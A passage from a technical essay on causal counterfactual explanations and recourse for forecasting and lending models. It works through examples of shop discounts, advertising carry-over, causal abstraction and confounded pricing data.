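| Gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues | 1.21, 78.0% | 1.16, 89.5% |

CounTS had the best ratio in both tests. In one recording, it kept the neighbouring segment at about seven breaths, while CounteRGAN raised the number to eight and the gradient search destroyed most of the rhythm. The improvement is modest, since at a ratio of 1.34 the part that should stay the same still changes about three-quarters as much as the part that should change.

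Yan and Wang call an explanation feasible if it changes immutable variables as little as possible, even if no action could produce it. The "action" in CounTS sets every value of the series directly, much as do(Sales := 110) sets the shop's sales. This leaves out how one breath affects the next and what would make a sleeper breathe differently. Limiting changes to immutable variables reduces the risk of giving someone advice meant for a younger person, but CounTS still treats each value in the window as if it could be changed without affecting the others.

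### A known diagram with unknown equations

The loan calculation needed the saving rate and the applicant's other factors. A lender may know that salary affects savings without knowing the equation, and can't always work it out from data. Plečko and colleagues show this with two models in which an applicant either has taken some action (X = 1) or hasn't (X = 0), and the lender approves scores of at least 1. U is an unobserved, normally distributed factor with mean 0 and variance 1.

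| | Score without the action | Score with the action |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | U | 1 + U |
| Model B | U | 1 − U |

Because the normal distribution is symmetric, 1 + U and 1 − U have the same distribution. Both models therefore predict the same records, and the same results for an experiment that assigned the action at random. Suppose an applicant hasn't acted and has a score of 0.5, so U is 0.5. Under model A, the action would raise the score to 1.5 and the lender would approve. Under model B, the score would stay at 0.5 and the lender would refuse. An experiment would show that half of the people who take the action reach a score of 1, but not whether this applicant would be one of them.

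*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a similar pair of models to prove that, without knowing the true equations, nobody can in general guarantee that an action will succeed if it affects other inputs. This holds for any amount or type of data.

They propose two methods that aim for a high probability of success instead. Both need the correct causal diagram and assume that there are no hidden confounders. The individual method assumes that each equation is an unknown function plus normally distributed noise. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a whole range of functions consistent with the records, and carries this uncertainty into the person's counterfactual. It accepts an action only if

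average model score − γ × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval. A larger γ makes the advice more cautious and usually more demanding.

The group method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how people who match the applicant on everything the action can't affect would fare, on average, if they took the action. In the loan example, it would ignore the applicant's extra $2,500 in savings. People with a salary of $90,000 have an average balance of $27,000, which puts them exactly on the threshold. The method would therefore recommend a salary of $90,000, although $85,000 is enough for this applicant. For someone whose savings are $2,500 below the average for their salary, $90,000 would be too little.

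Karimi and colleagues tested the methods on people simulated from known equations. The table shows how often the recommended action succeeded under those equations. The first three columns come from models with three variables. The last comes from a loan model with seven variables, in which the lender used a logistic regression.

| How the method obtains the equations | Linear | Curved, noise added on | Noise not simply added on | Loan model |
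|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting straight lines | 100% | 54% | 98% | 19% |
| Best-fitting curves | 90% | 91% | 70% | 41% |
| Gaussian process (individual method) | 100% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Neural network (group method) | 89% | 98% | 100% | 94% |

The straight-line method succeeded for only 19% of loan applicants, even though it had the right diagram. A search for the least demanding action tends to stop at the edge of approval, where a small error in the equations can lead to a refusal. Safety margins made the other methods more reliable, but also made their actions more demanding. In the loan model, the individual method's actions were on average 14% more demanding than the least demanding actions under the true equations, and the group method's were 50% more demanding. The 19% success rate was also the worst result by far. The straight-line method succeeded for 80% of applicants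 when the lender's model was a neural network, and for 94% when it was a random forest (a combination of many decision trees).

### When the direction of the arrows is uncertain

The causal diagram may be in doubt. Records show which variables are related, and which relationships disappear once other variables are taken into account, but several diagrams can imply the same pattern. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott et al., 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant. The data can't show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving, and the action that takes the least effort under either diagram fails under the other. Changing both savings and debt takes slightly more effort but works under both diagrams, because once the applicant sets both variables, it no longer matters which one usually affects the other.

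The worst-case method looks for the least demanding action that works under every candidate diagram. Sometimes no such action exists. For example, if a person can change only one variable and the lender's model depends only on another, changing the first is useless under any diagram in which the second affects the first but not the reverse. A second method therefore gives each diagram a weight and accepts actions that work under diagrams with, say, 80% of the total weight. Both methods fit a Gaussian process to each diagram, so they also allow for uncertainty in the equations.

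In simulations with a chain of 20 variables and 20 equally weighted diagrams, the worst-case method found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions succeeded under the true model. Requiring success under only 80% of the diagrams produced actions for 436 people, but only 184 succeeded. The looser rule allows an action to fail under up to four diagrams, one of which may be the true one. All 436 actions, including those that failed, had passed a second check against the fitted models.

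Relaxing the rule worked better in a partly artificial loan study. Li and colleagues compared four diagrams that fit the data equally well with a wider set of eight. In half of the eight, savings affected income instead of the reverse. When applicants could add to their savings directly, the worst-case method found actions for over 90% of them with either set. When they couldn't, it found actions for 200 of 1,000 applicants with four diagrams and only 19 with eight. Requiring success under only half of the eight diagrams raised the number from 19 to 202, and more applicants actually succeeded. The four extra diagrams were false, so ignoring them did no harm, but a real lender wouldn't know which diagrams it could safely ignore.

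Li and colleagues also assume no hidden confounders, and they supply the set of possible diagrams instead of estimating it from data. They warn that a weight of 80% does not mean an 80% chance of success.

### Is a doubtful causal model better than none?

One objection to all these methods is that nobody has the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this, but reply that the objection applies to any method that recommends actions, because treating the inputs as independent is also a causal assumption. In the loan example, it means that people save nothing from a raise, and in the spending example it means that α is zero. Karimi and colleagues add in their work on imperfect knowledge that a causal diagram at least makes its assumptions explicit, so that lenders and applicants can challenge them.

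This is a good argument against giving advice without considering causes at all, since zero is seldom the best guess for a saving rate or for α. But it doesn't show that a particular fitted model will give better advice than an edit. In the loan test, the straight-line equations used the right diagram, but the advice based on them still failed for most applicants. Karimi and colleagues left methods that treat inputs as independent out of that test because it was unclear whether such methods let the other inputs change and how to measure the effort of keeping them constant.

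A rough estimate of α can be enough to make a recommendation. If α is between 0.3 and 0.6, the applicant needs an income rise of between 0.71 and 1.25, so 1.25 is enough in every case. If α might be 1 or more, no income rise is safe to recommend. But if the applicant can cut spending by 0.5 without earning less, the lender will approve the application for any value of α, because spending has no descendants in this model.

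## Translating campaigns and price changes into input edits

An applicant who cuts spending changes an input to the lender's model. A shop manager can change prices and advertising, but neither is an input to a model that uses only past sales, so someone has to work out how a price or a campaign would change the sales figures. Wang and colleagues do this informally in their 14-day example. They call it "actionable" because a price increase could have caused the early dip in the edited sales and a campaign could have caused the later rise.

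They don't specify the size of the price increase, the kind of campaign or the cost of either. The caption to their chart describes the series as coming from the finance sector, so it may not record sales of a product whose price could be raised. The two actions would also interfere with each other. Some customers who find the price too high in the first week will wait until it comes down, and their postponed purchases will raise sales in the second week without any campaign. If the price stays high, the campaign has to increase sales despite the higher price.

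A manager who repeated the pattern over the next two weeks would also lose sales in the first week. The early dip presumably raises the forecast because it makes the later days look like part of a rising trend. A recovery in sales after a price increase ends is not a rising trend, but a model whose only input is sales can't distinguish the two.

### From an action to a path of inputs

An action-to-input map is a rule that gives the full set of model inputs that would result from an action in given circumstances:

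xᵃ = g(a, u)

Here a is the action, described in enough detail to carry out, such as "£5 off from Monday to Sunday, then back to full price". The circumstances u include the season, the weather, earlier advertising and how much of the product customers already have at home. The result xᵃ is a series of inputs. Karimi and colleagues use a map of this kind, F_A(F⁻¹(x)), for loan applicants, but it requires knowing the causal equations. A manager's map can be much cruder, such as a table of what earlier promotions did, as long as it covers every input the model uses.

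If A(u) is the list of available actions, the feasible edited inputs are

{ g(a, u) : a ∈ A(u) }

The set of input changes a manager can produce is usually tiny compared with the set a program searches. ForecastCF can change each of 14 daily figures separately, but a manager running a discount may be able to choose only its size and starting day. Customers' responses then determine the rest of the daily figures.

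People who start with an edit solve two problems in a row. The first line below is Wang and colleagues' own statement of their task, with α and β as the limits of the target band. The second is the step they leave to the reader:

1. x* = arg min over x′ of ‖f(x′) − α‖ + ‖β − f(x′)‖
2. a* = arg min over a ∈ A(u) of d(g(a, u), x*)

The alternative is to search the actions from the start:

a* = arg min over a ∈ A(u) of cost(a), subject to α ≤ f(g(a, u)) ≤ β

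CET-X lies in between, since it edits variables such as advertising but still minimizes a distance from their recorded values. Kinjo says one reason for editing past periods is that future values of the exogenous variables aren't available, so the program has nothing to measure the distance from. A search that minimizes cost avoids this problem because future costs can be estimated, for example by getting a printer's price for next month's leaflets.

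The order of the steps can change the answer. The shop's two-week model multiplies last week's sales by 0.6 and sales from the week before that by 0.3, then adds 10. The manager is planning the next two weeks, when the shop would otherwise sell 100 units a week, and wants the model to forecast sales of 109 units for the week after that. Suppose that each pound off the price sells two more units in the same week, but that customers would otherwise have bought 30% of those extra units a week later.

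The edit with the smallest sum of squared changes is +6 in week 1 and +12 in week 2. At two units per pound, that looks like discounts of £3 and £6. But the week 1 discount takes 1.8 purchases away from week 2, so the plan misses the target. The last column shows the total amount the shop gives away in price reductions.

| Plan | Discounts | Change in sales | Forecast | Given away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
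| Edit translated at two units per pound | £3, £6 | +6, +10.2 | 107.9 | £979 |
| Edit reproduced exactly | £3, £6.90 | +6, +12 | 109 | £1,091 |
| Cheapest plan that reaches the target | £0, £7.50 | 0, +15 | 109 | £863 |

The cheapest plan puts the whole discount in week 2, because a pound off in week 2 raises the forecast by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, while a pound off in week 1 raises it by only 0.3 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.24. This plan departs further from the original sales figures than the nearest edit does, but costs about a fifth less. If head office allows no discount above £6, no plan reaches the target, because even £6 off in both weeks raises the forecast only to 108.6. A search over edits would still return +6 and +12, even though no allowed discount could produce those changes.

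### What the map has to contain

"Two units per pound" describes a straight-line relationship between price and sales. Economists more often use the elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales change when the price changes by 1%. If the shop charges £20 and sells 100 units, two units per pound is an elasticity of 0.4, ignoring the minus sign. A rule that keeps the elasticity at 0.4 at every price predicts sales of 112 at £15 and 132 at £10, while the straight line predicts 110 and 120. The predictions are close for small price changes, so a manager can use either rule for a small edit, but the choice matters more for a large one.

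Advertising usually goes on working after the money is spent, because people remember it or take time to act on it. The standard way to represent this carry-over is a stock that decays geometrically:

stock this week = spending this week + θ × stock last week

where θ is the share that survives from one week to the next, between 0 and 1. Written out, the stock is this week's spending, plus θ times last week's, plus θ² times the spending of the week before, and so on. Marketing analysts call it "adstock". Suppose that θ is 0.5 and that every £10 of stock sells one extra unit. A single campaign of £100 then sells 10 extra units in its own week, 5 in the next and 2.5 in the one after, for an eventual total of 10/(1 − 0.5) = 20. If θ were 0.8, the total would be 50.

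A rise of +10 for one week only is therefore not feasible by advertising in this shop, because any campaign that causes it also causes +5 the week after. Two weeks at +10 cost £100 in the first week but only £50 in the second, since half of the stock is still there. The starting stock belongs to the circumstances u, so the same £100 leads to a different sales path in a shop that advertised last month. Many versions of the formula also make the response level off as the stock grows, since a household's second leaflet sells less than its first.

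Discounts tend to have the opposite aftereffect. When a product stores well, customers can buy next month's supply while it is cheap, so sales rise during the discount and fall afterward. If a bag of coffee lasts a household four weeks, the dip may be spread over all four. Sales can also dip before the discount if the shop announces it in advance, because some customers will wait for it. The path then starts on the day of the announcement.

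An action aimed at one product often changes the sales of others. Suppose a coffee discount sells ten extra bags, four of which replace tea the same customers would have bought. The edit is +10 for a model whose input is coffee sales and +6 for one whose input is the shop's total sales. If coffee and tea sales are separate inputs, an edit that raises only coffee doesn't correspond to this discount. A rival may also respond with its own discount, in which case the edit would depend on the rival's decisions too.

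Budgets and deadlines limit the actions in A(u). Leaflets may take two weeks to print, and a contract may fix the price until spring. Kinjo edits only recent periods, partly because advice about the past three months is easier to interpret than advice about ten years. A search over actions can include budgets and deadlines as explicit conditions, along with a rule that the price moves by no more than £2 from one week to the next. A penalty on the size of an edit can't represent a deadline, because even a small edit may need an action that would have to start tomorrow.

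### One discount and three possible next weeks

The shop's simpler model uses only one week's sales. The manager cuts the price from £20 to £15 for one week, then returns it to £20. Each pound off the price sells two extra units, so sales that week rise from 100 to 110, the figure given in the counterfactual explanation, and the model forecasts 106.

| What lies behind the extra purchases | Average sales next week |
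|---|---|
| Buying forms habits, so 60% of the extra purchases recur | 106 |
| Buying forms no habits; high weeks used to follow high weeks because of lasting demand, which the discount doesn't affect | 100 |
| The same, but customers also brought 30% of the extra purchases forward | 97 |

The model's forecast is the same in all three cases, so it is right only if buying forms habits.

The suggested edit of +10 also doesn't show what an action costs. Both the discount and the £100 campaign in the carry-over example match it, because each raises this week's sales to 110. If each unit costs the shop £10, the discount reduces the week's gross profit from £1,000 to £550. Even if buying forms habits, the extra sales in all later weeks add up to only 15 units, or £150 of gross profit. The campaign sells 20 extra units in total at full price and leaves the shop £100 better off.

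### One total, several routes

Advice to raise sales to 110 is thus incomplete, because the result depends on how the shop does it. Spirtes and Scheines analyse the same problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call a manipulation ambiguous if fixing a variable's value leaves the underlying causal variables undetermined. In their simplified medical example, total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which promotes heart disease, and HDL, which protects against it. In their made-up population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL.

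| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

A treatment that brings someone's total cholesterol to medium may leave them with a 10% or an 80% risk of heart disease, depending on their HDL and LDL levels. If HDL and LDL are independent, as in the diagram Spirtes and Scheines use, about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. A model trained on totals would predict that average for everyone with a medium total, though it is wrong for both groups.

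An experiment on total cholesterol might not reveal the problem. A trial of one drug would measure that drug's effect, but it wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total could do the reverse. Spirtes and Scheines consider four ways to answer someone who asks what a medium total does: give the whole range, weight the possibilities by their probability, reply "can't tell", or give one of the possible figures without a warning, which they call misleading. A forecasting model does something close to the last. For the shop, its figure may not even be a possible one, since the forecast of 106 is outside the range if the choice is between the discount that leads to 97 and the campaign that leads to 105.

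They also apply automatic methods for finding causes to their example, using 12 questions about whether changing one variable affects another. If no manipulation is assumed to be ambiguous, the answer to six of the questions is "can't tell". Allowing for ambiguity raises that number to ten. The extra caution is justified because, under the stricter assumption, the methods give the result that changing total cholesterol has no effect on a disease that HDL causes, although raising the total through HDL would increase the risk from 20% to 90%.

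The route to a total doesn't always matter. In another version of the example, a medium total means a 30% chance of heart disease whichever kind of cholesterol is high, so the total is enough to predict heart disease, but not the disease that HDL causes. Likewise, a shop may need only this week's total sales to decide how many units to reorder, but that total may be much less useful for predicting how many customers will come next week.

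### Does "the effect of sales" mean anything?

Epidemiologists have argued over the same question about obesity. In a 2008 abstract quoted in Pearl's *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), Hernán and Taubman objected that studies of how obesity affects mortality violate a condition called consistency. Consistency requires that a person who happens to have some exposure has the same outcome as they would have had if someone had given them that exposure. Hernán and Taubman argued that the studies don't specify which interventions on body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height) they are comparing, and that different ways of reaching the same index may lead to different mortality in the same person. Someone can lose weight through exercise or through illness, for example.

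Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, quote Hernán's summary that "causal questions are well-defined when interventions are well-specified". Hernán's reason is that policy makers can't translate an ill-defined effect into an effective intervention. VanderWeele (2018) formalizes this requirement. Setting X to x is well defined for an outcome if, for each individual, X = x, the state of the universe and the laws of nature together entail a single value of the outcome, or a single probability distribution for it. "Sales of 110" seems to fail this test when the outcome is next week's sales and the description leaves out how the shop made the 110 sales.

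Pearl replies that the objection confuses a state with the means of bringing it about. For Pearl, do(obesity := x) is a hypothetical, minimal intervention that sets obesity and leaves everything else alone, including diet and exercise. Its effect is the same however real people gain or lose weight. Anyone who wants the effect of a particular means can use do(diet := z), or define a separate operator that names the means. Pearl points out that physicians often talk about the effects of blood pressure, although they can change it only by methods that have other effects too.

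Pearl's best argument for such neutral effects is that people can reuse them. No law can simply stop people from smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking on cancer because it is a stable biological fact, whereas the effect of an advertising ban varies with how susceptible people are to advertisements. If smoking had no effect on cancer, a cigarette tax couldn't reduce cancer either. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives the formula for combining the two pieces of knowledge:

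E[Y given do(I)] = sum over x of P(x given do(I)) × E[Y given do(x)]

In a linear model, the effect of a practical action I on the outcome Y is the effect of I on the state X that it changes, multiplied by the effect of X on Y. If a pound off the price sells two extra units this week, and each extra unit leads to 0.6 more next week through habit, then a pound off adds 1.2 units next week and £5 off adds six. To assess a campaign, the manager would need a new figure only for its effect on this week's sales.

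The formula assumes that no hidden confounder affects both X and Y, and that the action affects the outcome only through X. Many promotions violate the second assumption. If the £5 discount also moves three purchases from next week to this week, next week's sales will be 103 instead of 106. A campaign that people remember next week also has an effect that doesn't pass through this week's sales. Because of these side effects, a manager needs a map for each type of action.

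Pearl also concedes that body mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a list of many factors would describe better. This weakens the comparison between sales and smoking, because weekly sales are coarse in the same way. They add up bags of coffee for tonight, bags for the cupboard and bags bought by people who usually shop elsewhere. A model that treats these purchases as interchangeable can define a neutral effect of do(Sales := 110), but that effect is of little use to someone choosing between a discount and a campaign. Pearl says something similar about partly specified actions such as "paint the wall red or blue", which produce a range of values without further assumptions.

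Hernán's rule would be too strict as a general account of causes. Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that heat waves cause deaths although nobody can prevent a heat wave, and that blood cholesterol was once impossible to control but can now be controlled. Similarly, a shop can reasonably conclude that a heat wave reduced its coffee sales. But the rule is hard to avoid when planning a change, because the manager will have to use some particular means to bring it about.

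Nobody can specify an action completely. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* notes that arguably no exposure strictly satisfies the consistency condition, and recommends being explicit about the variations an estimate covers. Even "£5 off for a week" leaves open whether the shop puts a sign in the window. The description is detailed enough once the remaining variations make little difference to the outcome. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a proposal by Yanovski and colleagues that suggests how to check this. Researchers would randomly assign people to treatments that reduce weight through different mechanisms, and similar improvements in health would support the conclusion that the weight loss itself caused them. A chain of shops could do the same with discounts and campaigns that have equal immediate effects, then compare sales in the following weeks.

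### When a total can stand for the actions behind it

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, state a condition under which a model with summary variables agrees with a more detailed one. Let τ be the function that computes the summaries, for instance by adding up purchases, and let ω match each action in the detailed model to an intervention in the summary model. The summary model is an "exact transformation" if

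distribution of τ(X) after action i = distribution of Y after do(ω(i)), for every allowed action i

where X stands for the detailed variables and Y for the summaries. One can then carry out the action in the detailed model and summarize the result, or summarize the action first and use the simpler model, and get the same answer. This is why engineers can reason about the temperature and pressure of a gas without following its molecules.

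ω must meet two further requirements. Every intervention in the summary model must correspond to at least one action, so if no action results in sales of 110, the model must exclude do(Sales := 110). If people can combine two actions, the corresponding interventions must also be compatible. Suppose that a discount brings sales to 110 and an additional campaign brings them to 120. The shop adds the campaign to the discount, but in the summary model do(Sales := 120) contradicts do(Sales := 110). Strictly, a discount doesn't even correspond to do(Sales := 110), because it adds ten units to whatever sales the weather brings instead of fixing sales at a set figure.

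Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, consider this condition too weak, because a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between models. They take two completely unrelated models, allow no actions in either and give one set of circumstances a probability of 1. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. They therefore require agreement in all circumstances u and not just in the overall distribution:

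τ(detailed result of action i in u) = summary result of ω(i) in τ′(u)

where τ′ summarizes the circumstances. They also let τ determine which actions correspond to which interventions, so that the modeller can't match them up arbitrarily.

This also applies to "sales up 10%" in a week when the shop would otherwise have sold 100 units. The example assumes that buying forms no habits, and it adds one more route to the increase, in which a rival shop runs out of stock that week and its customers come here until it restocks.

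| How sales reach 110 this week | Sales next week |
|---|---|
| £5 discount, with 30% of extra purchases brought forward | 97 |
| Rival out of stock, with its customers going back afterwards | 100 |
| £100 campaign, with half of its effect carrying over | 105 |

A model that contains only weekly sales represents all three routes as sales of 110, so it can give only one figure for next week and will be wrong about at least two of them. Beckers and Halpern warn at the start of their paper that modellers shouldn't replace several variables with their sum if different combinations with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

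One remedy is to allow fewer actions. If the manager will only ever use discounts, edits to weekly sales can represent them, with the rule that each extra unit sold this week means 0.3 fewer next week, rather than the 0.6 more that the forecasting model predicts. For a shop that only uses campaigns and has no stock of earlier advertising, each extra unit means 0.5 more. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that all their examples depend on the set of allowed actions and would fail with a larger one. The rival's empty shelves don't belong on the manager's list in any case, since the manager can't arrange them.

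The other remedy is to split the total, as doctors did when they began to measure HDL and LDL separately:

next week's sales = 100 − 0.3 × discount units + 0.5 × campaign units + 0 × diverted units

This rule handles all three routes. It needs records that show why customers bought, and a window of sales totals doesn't contain that information.

There are also cases in which totals are harmless. Rubenstein and colleagues prove one for linear models in which several causes affect several outcomes. Averages are enough if every cause has the same total effect, even when the effects fall on different outcomes. Suppose that a pound spent on leaflets sells one bag of coffee and three of tea, while a pound spent on radio sells two of each. Both sell four bags per pound, so the average spending on the two channels determines the average sales of the two products, however the shop divides its budget.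 If radio sold three bags of tea per pound instead, the division would matter. (With n causes, m outcomes and a total effect of a, the multiplier for the averages is an/m, as Beckers and Halpern write it. Rubenstein and colleagues leave out the n.)

Beckers and Halpern give a similar example with two campaign advertisements and 99 voters in three groups of 33. Members of the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A model that counts the votes in each group is accurate if the only possible actions are running or withholding the advertisements, but no intervention in the model clearly corresponds to persuading a single voter. A shop could group its customers in the same way to predict the effect of a leaflet, but not the effect of a salesperson's call to one large buyer.

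How long a change lasts also matters. Another theorem of Rubenstein and colleagues covers models that describe only the level at which a process settles, and it allows only interventions that hold a variable constant. In the version of the shop where buying forms habits, a permanent price cut of £5 raises sales to 110 in the first week and eventually to 125, because each week's extra sales feed into the next. A model of long-run sales would correctly give an effect of five units per pound, but anyone who used it to plan a one-week £5 discount would expect 25 extra sales and get ten.

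These conditions show how much someone assumes when they treat the result of a program's edits to an input window as advice. The program can set any value to anything. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) describes the ordinary case as a summary model whose variables can be set to any combination of values, which Beckers and Halpern call "strong" abstraction. They show that overlapping summaries can fail this standard. In a picture of 100 by 100 black or white pixels, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half can differ by at most 2,500, so nobody can set one without regard to the other. A forecasting model that reads both total sales and online sales has the same kind of restriction, and a program that raised online sales above the total would describe an impossible week.

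### Actions described in words

A manager could describe an action to the forecasting model in words instead of translating it into edited sales figures. *What if Tomorrow is the World Cup Final?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces forecasting under conditions written in ordinary language, including conditions that never occurred. For example, a user might ask how a traffic forecast would change if a concert were cancelled. A shop's condition could be "£5 off coffee from Monday to Sunday, announced in the window on Saturday". This specifies the means, size and timing of the action, which "sales up 10%" leaves out.

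The paper's method separates "mutable" from "immutable" factors in the text, and the paper reports that this makes forecasts more accurate. Its lay summary defines mutable factors as those likely to change and immutable factors as those that are fixed, but a factor that is likely to change may not be one the user can influence. The user can't control unexpected weather, which is one of the paper's examples of a changed condition, and only the organizers can cancel a concert. The user therefore still has to supply the list of available actions and their costs.

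Such a model also has to learn the effects that a hand-made map would include explicitly, such as carry-over and purchases brought forward. A forecast for a condition that never occurred can't be compared with a true series, and the paper proposes a way to evaluate forecasts without one. A precise description of the discount makes clear what the shop will do, but the model may still have learned about discounts from shops that, like the baker, cut their prices when trade was slow.

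## What must be true for the model's answer to hold in the world

Even when a manager describes a discount exactly and translates it correctly into every input, the program can only calculate the model's prediction for those inputs. Customers may respond differently from the prediction, and the size of the difference depends largely on how the shop set its prices in the past.

### The number and the thing it measures

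Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish the true feature of an object, such as the price on a shelf, from the input, which is the number someone enters into the algorithm. The two usually share a name, and the feature normally determines the input, but anyone can enter a different number, such as £16 when the price on the shelf is still £20.

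If someone sets some of the inputs to chosen values, which we can call x_set, the model's average output is

E[output given do(inputs := x_set)] = E[f(x_set, X_rest)]

where the average runs over the usual combinations of the remaining inputs, X_rest. This calculation is always possible. It requires no knowledge of how price, weather and sales affect one another, only that the inputs cause the output. Janzing and colleagues stress that the output here belongs to the system and is "not a property of the external world".

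Measuring an input's importance requires distinguishing between observing its value and setting it. Suppose a model returns its first input and ignores the second, but the two are always equal in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. Observing that the second input is 1 then lets someone infer that the output is 1. A popular scoring method based on such observations therefore gives the second input a quarter of a point of credit, although changing it would do nothing. Setting the input instead gives the correct score of zero. Setting inputs is therefore the right way to study a model, but it doesn't test whether the model is right about customers.

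Nixtla's *Test forecast sensitivity* describes a tool of this kind for the forecasting model TimeGPT. The tool replaces one input with its typical historical value, runs the forecast again and reports the difference. Nixtla calls this an "intervention" explanation, but warns users that it is "not a causal estimate". The warning is justified even in Nixtla's own example, which uses a year of simulated daily demand:

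demand = 118 − 2.4 × price + 16 × promotion + 0.55 × temperature + weekly pattern + noise

The promotion variable is 1 on promotion days and 0 on other days. The table compares the tool's results with the approximate differences that the rule implies. The tool's results are averaged over a seven-day promotion in the forecast period.

| Input | Difference in the forecast | Difference under the rule |
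|---|---|---|
| Promotion | +1.00 | +13.5 |
| Price | −1.00 | −3.5 |
| Temperature | −0.63 | −1.8 |

The figure for the promotion is 13.5 rather than 16 because the tool uses the historical average as its baseline for numerical inputs. Promotions ran on 56 of the 365 days, an average of 0.153, so the difference from the baseline is 16 × (1 − 0.153). If the tool treated the promotion as a category, the baseline would be a day without one and the difference would be 16. With either baseline, the effect in the model is less than a tenth of the promotion's real effect.

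Nothing hidden in the simulation affects both the promotion and demand, and an ordinary linear regression on the same data should come close to 16. TimeGPT's forecast hardly responds to the pattern, even though it is present in the data. Other models learn the pattern in their data perfectly, but that pattern doesn't reflect the causal effect.

### A shop that charges more when demand is high

Suppose that a shop's weekly sales follow the rule

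sales = 100 + D − 2 × (price − 20)

where D is seasonal demand, which is +20 in the high season and −20 in the slow season. The shop charges £24 in the high season and £16 in the slow one, and its records don't include the season.

| Season | Price charged | Sales | Sales if the price had been £20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | £24 | 112 | 120 |
| Slow | £16 | 88 | 80 |

In the records, a price that is £8 higher goes with 24 more sales. A model trained on them learns

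forecast = 100 + 3 × (price − 20)

and reproduces every week exactly. It predicts that raising the price from £20 to £24 will add 12 sales, but the true effect is a loss of 8. As in the baker's case, a program looking for a higher forecast would therefore suggest a higher price, which would reduce sales.

Hong, Hwang and Shankar (2026), in *From Forecasting to World Modeling*, give a formula for the error in a linear model. In the notation of this example, it is

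learned slope = true slope + k × Var(D) / Var(price)

where k is the amount by which the shop raises its price for each extra unit of seasonal demand, and Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Here k is 4/20 = 0.2, the variance of D is 400 and that of the price is 16, so the learned slope is −2 + 0.2 × 400/16 = +3. Some retailers do the reverse and give their deepest discounts when they expect strong demand. In that case k is negative, and the model exaggerates how much a price rise would reduce sales.

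More weeks of the same pricing would only give a more precise estimate of +3, because the number of weeks doesn't appear in the formula. Price changes unrelated to demand help because they add to the variance of the price without adding to the other terms. If such changes added 24 to the variance (typical moves of about £5), the learned slope would drop to zero. The model's predictions would then not change with price, which is still wrong but less harmful.

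Hong and colleagues tested several foundation models on simulated sales of 40 facial-tissue products in 731 stores. These models learn from large collections of other data and then make predictions from the records a user provides. When discounts grew deeper as hidden demand rose, more records generally improved the forecasts but not the predicted effect of a 10% price change. When discounts didn't depend on hidden demand, more records generally improved both. One of the models, CCPFN, was built to predict causal effects but did no better than the forecasting models. Its training examples were built on the assumption that the inputs include every common cause of price and sales.

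They also used real records from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. The true effect of price is unknown there, so they checked only whether each model predicted lower sales after a 10% price increase. The most accurate forecaster for crackers predicted a fall in 83% of cases, and the most accurate for breakfast cereals in 84%. An econometric method with less accurate forecasts predicted a fall every time. This test is easy to pass, since a model that always predicted a tiny fall would also score 100%.

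Checking a model's forecast accuracy or comparing it with another model may not reveal the error. In *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting*, Iyer (2026) simulated sales for stores whose merchants tended to schedule promotions for weeks with strong demand. A neural network overestimated the sales increase from promotions and price cuts by 33 to 40%, and LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, overestimated it by 26%. Yet the network's forecasts were more accurate for these stores than for stores that scheduled promotions at random, because a planned promotion signaled strong demand. The two models' estimates also largely agreed on which promotions added most to sales, but both models were trained on the same misleading records.

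The harm depended on what the merchant did with the figures. A merchant who kept the half of the promotions that the network ranked highest would still get over 99% of the extra sales that the best possible half would bring. But a merchant who ordered stock to match the network's figure for the increase in sales would be off by 44% to 48% of the true increase.

### Common causes, overlap and spillover

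Even if an action is well defined and sales will keep responding to their causes in the same way, estimating the action's effect from past records requires three further assumptions.

The first condition is that the records include every common cause of the action and the outcome. The shop above fails this condition because its records leave out the season. Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues give a subscription example in *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, where sales staff offer the biggest discounts to customers who seem least interested. In their simulation, discounts make customers slightly more likely to renew, but a prediction model predicts that customers with larger discounts are less likely to renew. Kinjo's method for editing advertising and similar inputs does not protect against this error, and Kinjo leaves unobserved variables to future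 work.

No analysis of the records can prove that they are complete. A useful first check is to ask the people who set the prices what information they used, and then see whether the records contain it. A second is a placebo test, which applies the same method to a period without the change being studied. Iyer found 54 episodes at Dominick's in which one store's regular prices differed from those of its neighbours for months, and 38 of them had enough comparison stores to measure the effect on sales. Iyer estimated that a 10% higher price reduced sales by about 3% over eight weeks. When Iyer moved the start dates back by 26 weeks, to before the price changes, the estimate was almost as large, so the first result can't be distinguished from a false alarm.

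The second assumption is called overlap, and it requires enough past variation in the action under similar circumstances. For an action that someone either takes or doesn't take, the condition is

0 < P(action given the recorded circumstances) < 1

The seasonal shop fails this test too. Suppose that it starts to record the season. All of the following rules then fit its records perfectly:

- sales = 100 + D − 2 × (price − 20)
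- sales = 100 + 0.6 × D
- sales = 100 + 3 × (price − 20)

The shop has never charged two different prices in the same season, so the data can't show which rule is right. A simple check is to make a table with a row for each season and a column for each price, and look for empty cells.

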